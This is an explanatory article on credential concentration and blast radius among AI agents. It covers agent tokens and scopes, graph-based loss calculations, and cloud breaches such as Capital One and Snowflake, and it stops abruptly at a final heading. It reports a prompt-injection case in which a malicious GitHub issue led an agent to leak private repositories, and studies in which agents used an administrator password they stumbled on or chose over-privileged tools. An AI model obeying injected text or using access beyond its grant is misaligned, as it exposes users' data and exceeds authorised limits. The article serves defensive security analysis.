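# Credential concentration and blast radius in ecosystems of internet-connected AI agents

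## What credentials AI agents hold and what blast radius means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and online services. Most of these services require proof of permission, so an agent has to hold credentials such as API keys, access tokens, passwords and private keys. One agent may hold credentials for a mailbox, a calendar, a code repository and a cloud account. A platform that serves many agents may hold credentials for thousands of people, and one wrong setting can then expose them all, as happened at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a misconfigured database exposed every registered agent. In security engineering, a component's blast radius is everything an intruder can read, change or spend after compromising it.

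The blast radius depends on what the credentials permit, which is usually much more than the agent's task requires.

### Five credentials for one errand

Suppose a developer runs OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. A colleague has emailed her about a bug and asked to postpone Thursday's review. She tells the agent to read the email, move the meeting, write the fix and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code that others can inspect before accepting.

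To receive that message, OpenClaw needs a credential, the token of its bot account on the chat service. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the program reads most chat tokens from its configuration or from environment variables, which are named settings that an operating system gives a program when it starts. Environment variables are convenient because secrets don't have to appear in the code, but any other program the agent starts normally receives a copy of them.

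OpenClaw then sends the request to a model provider together with an API key, a long random string that the provider issued to the developer's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes such keys as bearer secrets, meaning that possession is enough to use one and the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. The key covers an account or an endpoint and isn't limited to a particular task, so anyone who copies it can run models at the developer's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. OpenClaw keeps the key in a small database file on her disk and uses it again before every later step, because the model chooses each one.

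The agent reads the mail through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data services. Instead of giving this server her password, the developer signs in with the mail provider once and approves a request. The provider then issues tokens under OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a person's behalf at another service. An access token accompanies each call and typically expires after about an hour. A refresh token lasts much longer, often until someone revokes it, and is used only to obtain new access tokens. OpenClaw stores both in a second database file, alongside the client secrets that identify the program to the service. A thief who copies that file can therefore keep obtaining new access tokens for as long as the refresh token remains valid.

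An OAuth token's permissions depend on its scopes, the named sets of actions that the user approved. One Gmail scope lets an app see only headers and labels, another lets it only send mail, a third lets it read messages and settings, and a fourth lets it read and send. The broadest also lets it delete mail permanently. None of these scopes limits access to a single conversation. Even if an agent needs only one message, the read-only scope lets it read the whole mailbox, including any password-reset links that other services have sent there.

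Calendars work much the same way. The scope for editing events covers all the user's calendars, and the full calendar scope also allows sharing calendars or permanently deleting them, according to Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*. By default, colleagues in a Google Workspace organization can see one another's primary calendars, so a read-only token from one employee also exposes everyone else's, according to an engineer's notes, *Google Workspace API access* (2025). The consent screen mentions only the data of the employee who grants access.

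For the pull request, the agent needs to write code and open pull requests in one repository. GitHub's newer "fine-grained" personal access tokens can grant almost exactly that access, since the user picks the repositories and sets each permission separately. The older "classic" tokens cannot be limited this narrowly, and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that a classic token can reach every repository its owner can reach. When introducing the replacement, GitHub (2022) acknowledged that classic tokens could last indefinitely. GitHub now deletes tokens that nobody has used for a year, but this does not affect tokens in daily use. Classic tokens persist partly because a fine-grained token cannot be used to contribute to a public project where its owner is not a member, or to access several organizations at once.

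Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, measured the gap between the access an agent has and the access its task needs, using an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server. With a classic token that has the general repository scope, the agent can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. Summarizing one project's open issues requires two read-only tools in one repository.

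This errand takes a few minutes and uses five credentials, and the agent can usually reach others that the errand does not need. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what coding agents typically inherit from a developer's machine: an SSH key for logging in to servers, a cloud profile, and a token for publishing software packages. Add-ons let more programs use these credentials. A skill, for example, is a downloadable bundle of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. Auth0, which sells authorization services for agents, objected that OpenClaw skills declared no permissions at installation and received no scoped tokens of their own, but used whatever credentials the agent had.

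A company that sets up one agent for its whole staff may use a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. In Google Workspace, an administrator can give such an account domain-wide delegation, which lets it act as any user in the organization within the scopes the administrator approved. If those scopes include reading email, anyone who has the account's key can read every employee's mailbox.

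OAuth's scopes are coarse, but it lets a user approve a limited grant and later withdraw it. Much agent software doesn't use it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis excludes companies' private servers, which may be better or worse.

### Credentials a service checks and credentials it must present

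For each of these secrets, the service that accepts it and the agent that sends it can store different things.

GitHub only needs to check the tokens it receives, so it can store a hash of each one, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The service hashes each incoming token and compares the result with the stored value. Saltzer and Schroeder described this method for passwords in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and credited the idea to Roger Needham. They cautioned that an attacker who steals the hashes only has to find the password that produces a given hash, not reverse the function in general. In a study of some 300 passwords that people had chosen themselves, more than half were short enough to guess by trying every possibility or came from something like the owner's name or birth date. A long random API key does not have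 this weakness, so a service that hashes the keys it issues reveals very little if someone copies its table of hashes.

The agent cannot protect its token by storing only a hash, because it has to send the token itself and GitHub will not accept a hash in its place. The token is a presented credential, and whoever presents it must store it in a form from which the original can be recovered. NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026) reports that the company's own agent tool, NemoClaw, keeps its keys in a plaintext file protected by file permissions rather than encryption. Such permissions keep out other users of the machine but not programs that run under the same account, as the agent often does.

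Encryption helps against a stolen disk or backup, but less against an intruder who controls the running program, because that program must be able to decrypt the credential to use it. OpenClaw lets users replace plaintext secrets in its configuration with references to a secret store. According to its documentation, this does not isolate one process from another, so the agent can still use its ordinary file tools to open any readable copy left on disk. Presented credentials tend to leave copies behind. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) draws on a list of MCP risks from OWASP, a foundation for software security, whose first entry covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens and secrets left in model memory or protocol logs.

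A program signs a message with a private key without sending the key, so the recipient learns nothing it could reuse. But the signer still needs the key in usable form, and unless dedicated hardware does the signing, an intruder can copy it like any other file.

The same company can both check keys and present them. A platform only checks the keys it issues for its own interface, so it can hash them all, and storing them in readable form is an avoidable mistake. If the platform also lets customers paste in their keys for a model provider, it must present those keys to the provider, so a recoverable copy has to exist somewhere. The questions are then where that copy is kept and who can reach it.

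### Blast radius and the older ideas behind it

Computer security had most of the needed concepts decades before agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "domain" for the set of objects that a principal, meaning an accountable user or program, may access. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as all the pairs of operation and resource that it can bring about at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. Blast radius is a similar concept, but it starts from a component that has failed, which may be the agent, a laptop, a database or a supplier. For example, if the developer's classic GitHub token leaks, its blast radius is every repository she can reach, although she created it for a single pull request.

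Credential concentration means keeping many credentials, whether they belong to one person or many, in one store that a single failure can open. OpenClaw's database of OAuth tokens is a small example, and a hosting platform's table of customer keys is a large one. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to a vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of the diamonds inside. They also advised designers to minimize mechanisms that many users share and depend on. Concentration goes against that advice, usually for good commercial reasons, since a shared store is cheaper to run and easier to guard than a thousand separate ones.

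Least privilege is the best known of their principles. It holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, a token might allow writing to only one repository. Practice falls far short of this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's survey of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. The cloud figure probably overstates the excess, because a permission that nobody has used yet, such as the right to restore a backup, may still be necessary, but the gap is still very large. Least privilege is even harder to apply to agents, because nobody knows in advance what the next task will need. A token suited to summarizing issues lacks the permissions to fix a failing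 build, and a user who has had to replace it twice will be tempted to issue a broad one.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises but does not select. A program can therefore use more authority than it needs without anyone deciding that it should. The paper's example is opening a file in Unix. The program names the file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. In the same way, a test script that an agent starts can read the developer's cloud profile, even though nobody granted the script access to the cloud.

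Ambient authority makes the confused deputy possible. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could store usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

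The compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user's request, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. Tymshare tried adding a system call to switch between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a single token that both names a file and grants access to it, so a user could direct the output only to a file they were allowed to write.

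### What agents change

An agent is a deputy like Hardy's compiler, but with many more sources of authority and input. It acts with the user's authority on every service she has connected it to, and it reads text from anyone who can email her or file a bug report.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. The attacker can write the instructions into the agent's input (direct injection) or leave them in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves (indirect injection).

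Surapani and colleagues treat the attack as a way around authorization more than as a flaw in the model, since the agent ends up acting on a stranger's text with the user's authority. In a 2025 case that both Ganesan and Parkinson and colleagues discuss, a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request, all of which the agent's token permitted. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. Such a token would also have kept the agent from doing the user's next job.

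Untrusted text matters so much for agents because it can influence which permissions they use. A conventional service account, Surapani and colleagues note, runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance. A backup script may hold a token that can delete everything, but its code contains no step that does so, and the excess permission goes unused unless there is a bug or a break-in. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that an agent's model instead works out the sequence of actions as it goes, from the task and whatever it has read. The code therefore no longer limits which permissions are used, and a stray instruction might trigger any permission that the agent's tools can exercise. If credentials are stolen outright, a token does the same damage whether it came from an agent or a backup script, and agents add to the risk mainly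 because they hold so many tokens.

Those tokens also belong to unrelated services, and some dangers arise only from the combination. Parkinson and colleagues use the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. An agent that can read private files, read strangers' text and post public comments can leak a file, even though reading a file or posting a comment is harmless by itself. Reviewing each credential separately would not reveal this risk.

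Agents also start other programs. A coding agent runs tests, installs packages and calls command-line tools, and Ganesan points out that the agent's own safeguards do not monitor what these subprocesses do. The subprocesses inherit the agent's environment variables and can read its files. Once the agent installs a malicious package, an attacker therefore doesn't need to fool the model.

People don't check every step an agent takes, either. Many agents ask for approval before a risky action, but they work quickly and ask often. Parkinson and colleagues cite the vendor of one coding agent, whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but the figure doesn't show how many did. Agents also don't reliably choose the least privileged tool that would work. In a test of 544 scenarios cited in the same paper, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more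 privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases, even though a weaker one would have sufficed.

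## How to calculate the blast radius of a compromised credential store

Drawing the credentials as a graph and following it outward from the compromised store is a better way to measure blast radius than counting the credentials in the store, because some credentials give access to nothing and others open further stores. If each resource has a value and each credential has a probability of working, the expected loss can be calculated from the same graph.

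### The graph

The graph's nodes are stores, credentials and resources. An edge from a store to a credential means "contains", and an edge from a credential to a resource means "gives access to". A resource can also be a store. The blast radius of a store is everything reachable from it along these edges. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent authorization, similarly describes impact scope in a permission graph.

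Suppose a platform's database contains a token for a developer's mailbox. The mailbox contains a password-reset link for her code-hosting account, and a repository in that account contains a key to a production server. The server is then within the database's blast radius, even though the database holds no credential for it.

A computer can search such a graph quickly, but finding all the edges is hard, especially the "contains" edges that nobody intended. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports that agents with restricted accounts sometimes came across an administrator's password in a table, and in 24 of 4,032 trials they used it. A review of the agents' own permissions would not have shown that access.

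The search also needs a stopping rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorization decision is required. The radius therefore includes a payment that a token can make alone, but not one that needs a second person's approval. This exclusion only makes sense if the second person actually reviews the payment, and the approval rates for agents' permission prompts give some reason to doubt that.

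Some edges require two things at once. A refresh token, for instance, often works only with the client secret of the program that obtained it. An attack may also require several tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found only two that had every tool needed for a complete attack of the type it studied, but an agent usually connects to several servers and can combine their tools.

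Edges also change over time. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) tracked the permissions of programs' accounts in a large Azure tenant (one customer's part of Microsoft's cloud). Some accounts repeatedly cycled through the same permission levels. An account that can only read today may have been an owner last month and may become one again, so Parisel would score it as an owner. That seems right if the thief holds a long-lived credential and can wait, but current permissions are a better guide if the thief has to act today.

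### Value and probability

The expected loss from a compromised credential store is the sum of v(r) × q(r) over every resource r in the blast radius. Here v(r) is the value assigned to the resource, and q(r) is the estimated probability that at least one path to it works when the thief tries.

The weights are a matter of judgment. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer, but they intend these weights to rank an agent's choices, not to estimate loss. The weights also ignore confidentiality, even though reading a mailbox can do more harm than writing to a test repository.

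The probabilities need care wherever two paths lead to the same place. In an invented example, a store contains credentials for these three accounts:

- a mailbox worth 500, whose token works with probability 0.9;
- a code account worth 300, whose token works with probability 0.8;
- a model account worth 50, whose key works with probability 0.7.

The thief can also enter the code account through a password reset, which succeeds half the time once the mailbox is open, so this second path works with probability 0.45. If the two paths are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.89, and the expected loss is 450 + 267 + 35 = 752. Adding the two probabilities instead gives 1.25 for the code account and an expected loss of 860, more than the 850 that all three accounts are worth.

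The simple sum is still useful for searching through possible designs, and Taipale and Lainio (2026) use one this way in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*. For each point where a compromise could start, they multiply the probability of that compromise by the total weight of the services it reaches, then add up the results. Because this can count a service several times, it gives an upper limit on the expected loss, whether or not the compromises are independent. The limit is close to the expected loss when the probabilities are small. They then compute the exact expected loss for the best candidates, under stated assumptions about how failures depend on one another.

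An average over starting points doesn't measure the blast radius of a particular credential store. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) estimates the share of a network that an intruder would compromise from a typical machine. In a network of 1,000 machines where one reaches all the others and the rest reach only themselves, that average is 0.2%, but an intruder who starts from that one machine can reach the whole network.

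### A graph of a real organization

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied reachability to an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. Its graph had 351,919 nodes (machines, accounts and security groups) and about 4.5 million edges, which recorded logins, group memberships and administrative rights over eight and a half days in 2007. An intruder on one machine could use the identity of anyone logged in there, take over other machines where that person was an administrator, and repeat the process.

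From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. The program then looked for small sets of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces, and it learned from a reviewer's decisions which removals were practical. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, only 41 of 1,000 machines could reach more than 1,000 others. The ten rounds took less than three hours, not counting the time needed to make the changes.

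Simpler rules did much worse with the same number of proposals. Removing administrative rights from groups with many members and many machines left 503 such starting points. Limiting where powerful accounts could log in left 776, and using both rules together left 240. An edge's importance depends on what it connects, which a list sorted by size does not show.

These counts include edges that a firewall might block, and they leave out software flaws, which would add edges. In agent ecosystems too, a few credentials, such as a service account that can act as any employee, probably account for much of the reach.

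### Ten thousand users with eight credentials each

In the next example, also invented, 10,000 people use agents and each person has eight credentials, for a total of 80,000. For now, every credential has the same value and works when the thief tries it.

If the users host their own agents, each has an independent 2% risk per year of losing all eight credentials. On average, 200 users are hit in a year. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, is 14, so the total varies little and falls between 172 and 228 in about 95 years out of 100.

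Now suppose all of them move to one professionally run platform, which has a 1% risk per year of losing everything. The average number of users affected falls to 100 a year, but in any given year either nobody loses anything or a thief takes all 80,000 credentials. The chance of at least one such theft in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

Finally, the platform divides its users into 20 parts of 500, each with its own encryption key and its own 1% annual risk of compromise. The average remains 100 users a year because each user still faces the same risk. Each event exposes 4,000 credentials, but events are more frequent. The chance that at least one part is compromised is 18% in a given year and 87% over ten years.

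| Arrangement | Average users hit per year | Standard deviation | Credentials lost in one event | Chance of losing all 80,000 within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted | 200 | 14 | 8 | Negligible |
| One platform | 100 | 995 | 80,000 | 9.6% |
| Platform in 20 independent parts | 100 | 222 | 4,000 | Negligible |

The split makes the worst event smaller without changing the average. In a different model, Taipale and Lainio found that splitting can also lower the average, by up to 36% when they divided a demonstration system of 32 services into as many as six domains. The average fell because services in their system pass credentials on to other services, and smaller domains leave fewer services upstream of each one. They assumed no risk that a domain's central issuer fails, and note that an equal risk for every issuer would add the same amount to every design. Their other risk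 figures were also synthetic, so the 36% reduction is a result under one set of assumptions.

### When the parts fail together

The last row of the table assumes that the parts fail independently. Suppose instead that the 20 parts share an administrator account, and that a fifth of each part's 1% annual risk comes from the theft of that account. Each part then has a 0.8% risk of its own, and all the parts share a 0.2% annual risk of being lost together. The average loss is still about 100 users, but the chance of a total loss within ten years rises from practically nothing to 2%. A shared key service or a flaw in shared code has the same effect. If every failure came from a shared cause, splitting the store would not reduce the chance of a total loss.

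In the graph, a shared cause is a node with edges into several parts. Taipale and Lainio give the example of services in one domain that accept credentials from an issuer in another. A thief who controls the issuer can enter both domains, even though the diagram shows them as separate. Taipale and Lainio recommend tracing what each issuer can reach before choosing a design.

Formal guarantees about blast radius can leave out the key service. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that blast radius never grows as agents delegate work to other agents, provided that each receives at most the permissions of the agent before it and inherits the record of how much of a fixed damage budget has been spent. The proof assumes that an intruder cannot compromise the services that decide on permissions and manage keys, so the guarantee covers a compromised sub-agent but not a compromised key service.

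The self-hosted users may not be independent either, since they could all run the same agent program. Suppose half of each user's 2% risk comes from a flaw in that program which appears about once in twenty years and exposes a fifth of all installations. The average is still about 200 users a year, but a year with the flaw exposes about 2,080 users and more than 16,000 credentials. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of AI risks from an insurer's side, distinguishes a single point of failure from correlation, where one outside trigger hits many independent deployments. An insurer would have to hold reserves against both the platform's database, which is a single point of failure, and the shared flaw, which is a case of correlation.

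*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much correlation between agents' financial losses can raise the capital needed to cover them. In its model, the expected loss is $59 per agent, and a single agent needs $2,245 in capital to cover losses at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, that falls to $153 per agent, because bad outcomes rarely coincide. If all 256 run on the same base model, it is $782 per agent.

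### How lifetime changes the count

The calculation so far assumes that every stolen credential works. Suppose instead that each user's eight credentials open eight different accounts, four with API keys that never expire and four with access tokens that last an hour. A thief copies the platform's database once and tries the credentials a day later. If nobody has revoked the API keys, they open 40,000 accounts, while the access tokens open none because they have expired.

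If the database also holds the refresh tokens for those four services, along with any client secrets needed to use them, all 80,000 accounts are exposed again and the short lifetime of the access tokens does not protect users. Keeping the refresh tokens in a separately keyed store would halve the loss from this theft, as long as the thief cannot get from one store to the other.

Dunagan and colleagues studied Kerberos, an older login system with the same structure, which many organizations use. A user's machine keeps a ticket-granting ticket and uses it to obtain separate tickets for other machines. In one test, they assumed that every ticket-granting ticket disappeared immediately after login. The median intruder still reached more than 700 machines within a day, because people kept logging in to machines that the intruder already controlled. Short lifetimes protect well against an intruder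 who copies a store once and leaves, but much less against one who stays and can read each new token as it arrives.

### For and against centralizing

In the example, moving to the platform halved the average loss only because the platform's assumed risk was half that of the users. There is some evidence that scattered operators secure their servers poorly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 40.55% of about 7,973 live servers exposed their tools without authentication. All 119 testable servers that used OAuth had at least one flaw. However, some of the open servers may offer nothing sensitive, and the study did not compare the servers it measured with large professional platforms.

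Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a similar argument about Windows in *CyberInsecurity*, which called the dominance of one operating system a danger to society. Nearly all computers had the same flaws, so a single worm could spread from each victim to the next. Spare computers protect well against random faults, but not against an attack that works on the spares too. *CyberInsecurity* therefore recommended using different kinds of systems.

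The report treats unique and valuable targets, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, as a separate problem. Defenders can identify these targets and concentrate on protecting them. A central credential store is closer to such a target, so the report offers some support for centralizing, provided someone pays for the defenses. Its warning about identical systems applies more directly to ten thousand home installations of the same agent.

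Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later found weaknesses in its argument. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that computers with the same software still differ in their networks, settings and updates, and that the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. This is why the common flaw in the example exposes only a fifth of the installations. A central database has no such variety to slow a thief down. Schneier also argues that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two, and that two variants are little better than one.

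Other critics of software diversity pointed to its cost and the number of different systems it would require. In *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith observed that airlines standardize their fleets to save money, even though a design defect could ground every plane. Bradner (2004) accepted that ten operating systems with no shared code would leave only about a tenth of an organization at risk from any one flaw, but could not think of more than three realistic candidates. In a debate reported by eWEEK, Microsoft's Scott Charney said defenders would need millions of variants if a very small share of machines can do broad harm.

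These objections are weaker against separate keys. Writing a second operating system takes years, while a platform can generate a new key for each customer with almost no effort. Separate keys limit what a thief can do with one stolen key, but the same program still uses all the keys, so a flaw in that program can expose every customer.

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) describes a workshop for the US Air Force whose participants distinguished attacks that exploit bad settings, software flaws, and misplaced trust between machines. Using one expert-built configuration across machines reduces the risk from bad settings but makes a software flaw more damaging. According to the report, combining many servers under one virtual-machine manager, the program that keeps them apart, also lets an intruder who compromises the manager control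 them all. The participants expected bad settings to be the most common weakness but had no data on how often each type of attack occurred.

Variety can even help an attacker if the machines trust one another, because the attacker only needs to break into the weakest one. If an intruder in any of the split platform's 20 parts could move on to all the others, the chance of losing everything would be 18% a year, compared with 1% for the undivided platform.

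The choice also depends on whether one theft of 80,000 credentials is worse than 10,000 thefts of eight. If harm grew with the square of the number of users hit in a year, the single platform would be about 25 times as bad as self-hosting, despite its lower average. The square is arbitrary, but harm could grow faster than the number of users because a large theft could overwhelm the people who have to replace the credentials. However, a thief may not have time to use 80,000 credentials, and one alert can get them all revoked, whereas a person whose laptop leaks eight may never find out.

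The 1% annual risk is hard to check. A bigger store attracts more capable thieves, so its risk may rise as it grows, and Taipale and Lainio acknowledge that their model takes such probabilities as given. A clean record over a platform's first three years wouldn't confirm the estimate either, because a platform with a 1% annual risk has a 97% chance of avoiding a total loss in that time, and one with a 10% risk still has a 73% chance.

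## What the record of cloud misconfigurations shows

Researchers have been counting publicly accessible cloud stores for more than ten years. Nobody can directly observe a platform's annual risk of losing its credential store, so these counts and investigations of a few large thefts are the best evidence on how stores become exposed and what limits the loss. Most of this evidence predates AI agents, whose credentials now sit in the same kinds of storage, databases and cloud accounts.

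### Counting open buckets

A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3. Its owner can let strangers list the files, read them or write new ones. There is no public directory of buckets, so anyone who wants to count the open ones has to guess bucket names or collect the names from other sources.

In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) tried about 8.8 million possible names for cloud storage buckets between February and June 2018. They took the names from short letter combinations, altered dictionary words, links on popular websites and records of past domain lookups. Of the names tried, 240,461 belonged to real buckets. Strangers could list the contents of 34,145 of those buckets (14.2%), read at least some files in 27,492 and write to 6,599. To protect privacy, the researchers classified files by extension without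 opening them. Judging by the extensions, 249 readable buckets held database dumps, and 84 held files in a format often used for private keys and certificates.

New S3 buckets were already private by default in 2018, so someone had changed the settings of every open bucket. Some owners surely did so on purpose, since many websites serve images from public buckets.

The number of public buckets found also depends on how well researchers guess bucket names. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained on real bucket names, much as password crackers learn from leaked passwords. The system found 2.7 times as many public buckets as earlier techniques, and 5.8 times as many that gave strangers full write and delete access. Earlier studies had mostly tried simple names, and buckets with harder names turned out to be no safer.

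Since then, standing indexes have replaced one-off scans. One of them, GrayhatWarfare, lets users search the file listings of open buckets. *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025) reports that it listed 647,673 open buckets at four cloud providers in July 2023, 416,693 in September 2023 and 453,296 in January 2024. Owners close buckets, new ones appear, and the service removes entries on request.

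The newest count comes from *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026), published by a seller of VPN software. It reports 535,480 listable buckets at five providers, containing 19.6 billion files, in an index from March 2026. Ten months earlier, the security vendor Cyble (2025) had announced 200 billion exposed files at seven providers. The later count is about a tenth of the earlier one, which probably reflects differences in what each tool indexes more than a real change in exposure. Single scans also don't show how long services stay open. *Ollama in the Wild*, a 2026 study of exposed servers that run language models, notes that earlier studies rarely lasted more than a few months and so underestimated this duration.

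None of these indexes records how many buckets are closed, so none gives a rate. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that 1.48% of its customers' S3 buckets were public, a rate it can calculate because Datadog's monitoring software sees all of those buckets. This is about a tenth of the 2018 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Datadog's customers pay for monitoring and their buckets include many that guessing names would not have found.

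The number of open buckets that contain working credentials is even harder to determine. Zukas counted 685,047 files whose names suggest credentials or keys, but this includes certificates, which are often meant to be public, and nobody opened the files. El Yadmani and colleagues downloaded code and configuration files with ten common extensions, searched them for certain types of secret and tested whether each secret still worked. They found 215 that did, some of which could have compromised a whole organization. This is a lower limit, because they only looked for secrets they could test without intruding. The security vendor Tenable reports that 9% of public cloud storage holds sensitive data, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* (2025), but this category includes other confidential data as well as passwords and API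 keys.

### Open databases behind mobile apps

Bucket scans show which stores are open but not why. *Why Does Your Data Leak?* (Zuo, Lin and Zhang, 2019) looked for causes in 1,609,983 Android apps. Many apps keep their data with a cloud provider, which issues the developer two kinds of key. An app key identifies the app and permits very little, so it can safely ship inside the app. A root key gives full access and should stay with the developer. The researchers' tool extracted the keys from each app's code, then sent requests to test whether the server would release data, without retrieving any.

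The tool found 15,098 apps with exposed back ends. Some had more than one fault:

| Service | Fault | Apps | Share of apps using the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Storage account's master key in the app | 103 | 9.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | Full-access key for notifications in the app | 113 | 10.1% |
| Amazon | Root key in the app | 569 | 8.4% |
| Amazon | Storage open to strangers | 1,111 | 16.4% |
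| Google Firebase | Database open to anyone | 6,380 | 6.3% |
| Google Firebase | Database open to any logged-in user | 9,023 | 8.9% |

Misplaced keys account for fewer than one in twenty of these faults, but they can have a much larger blast radius. An open Firebase database exposes one app's data, while an Amazon root key gives access to every resource in the developer's account.

The 8.9% in the last row is probably well below the true share, because the tool could test for this fault only where it managed to create a user account, which was in 13,506 of the 101,380 Firebase apps. About two-thirds of those had the fault. The true share is uncertain because apps that accept automated sign-ups may be less carefully built than the rest. The developers had written a rule that checked whether a user was logged in but forgot to check whose data the user was asking for. The same mistake now appears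 in the row-level security of apps built with AI tools.

Zuo and colleagues examined ten popular vulnerable apps for each of the three providers, and 26 of the 30 held private data such as photos and messages. Hiding an app's code from inspection gave no reliable protection. The providers were partly to blame, since one of Microsoft's own code examples put the master key in the app. Microsoft corrected the example after the researchers reported it.

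### Capital One: one role and 700 buckets

In March 2019 an intruder copied credit card applications that Capital One, a US bank, kept in Amazon's S3 storage service. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, filed in Seattle that July, a misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers. The intruder obtained credentials there for a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on in Amazon's cloud. The role allowed its user to list the bank's storage buckets and copy files from them, and the intruder had a list of more than 700 buckets or folders. The bank estimated that the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It learned of the theft four months later, when a stranger emailed a tip.

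The firewall fault let the intruder in, but the role's permissions determined how much data the intruder could take. According to the complaint, Capital One said the role did not normally list buckets. Amazon told a US senator that the permissions were probably broader than the bank had intended. A firewall doesn't normally need to read credit card applications, so a role limited to what the firewall needed would probably have exposed few or none of them.

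Encrypting the files didn't help, because the intruder's access also allowed decryption. Capital One had limited the damage by replacing most US Social Security numbers with stand-in values and protecting the originals by a separate method with separate keys. The breach affected 100 million people but exposed only about 140,000 of those numbers, along with about a million Canadian social insurance numbers. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million for moving major systems to the cloud without first assessing the risks properly.

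Roles like this one remained common. Five years after the theft, Datadog found that 17.6% of its customers' virtual servers at Amazon had excessive access to data, such as permission to read every bucket in the account.

### Snowflake: old passwords at many customers

The 2024 thefts from Snowflake customers had nearly the opposite structure. Snowflake hosts databases for companies, each in a separate account. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated, reported in June 2024 that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 potentially affected organizations. Every case Mandiant handled began with a customer's stolen login, and it found no break-in at Snowflake itself.

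Malware on the computers of employees and contractors had collected these passwords, in some cases as early as 2020. At least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had credentials that were known to have been exposed before. The passwords still worked because nobody had changed them, and the accounts did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The affected customers also hadn't restricted logins to trusted networks.

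Isolation between tenants held, so one customer's password exposed only that customer's data, but that could still be an enormous amount. AT&T told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the thieves had copied records of nearly all its wireless customers' calls and texts from about six months of 2022, though not their contents.

The thieves could then use the same method on the next customer. The accounts were separate but failed for the same reason, because Snowflake left it to each customer to turn on two-factor authentication and many had not.

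It's hard to say how much each missing safeguard contributed, because Mandiant investigated victims, and a proper comparison would also need customers whose passwords had leaked but whose accounts weren't breached. A second factor would have stopped a login that relied only on a stolen password, and so would changing the password after the malware was gone. An agent working unattended can't answer a prompt on somebody's phone, so it needs a different second barrier, such as a private key or a restriction on where it can connect from.

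Snowflake responded by changing a default. From October 2024, new accounts required a second factor for human users unless an administrator decided otherwise.

### Safe defaults and warnings

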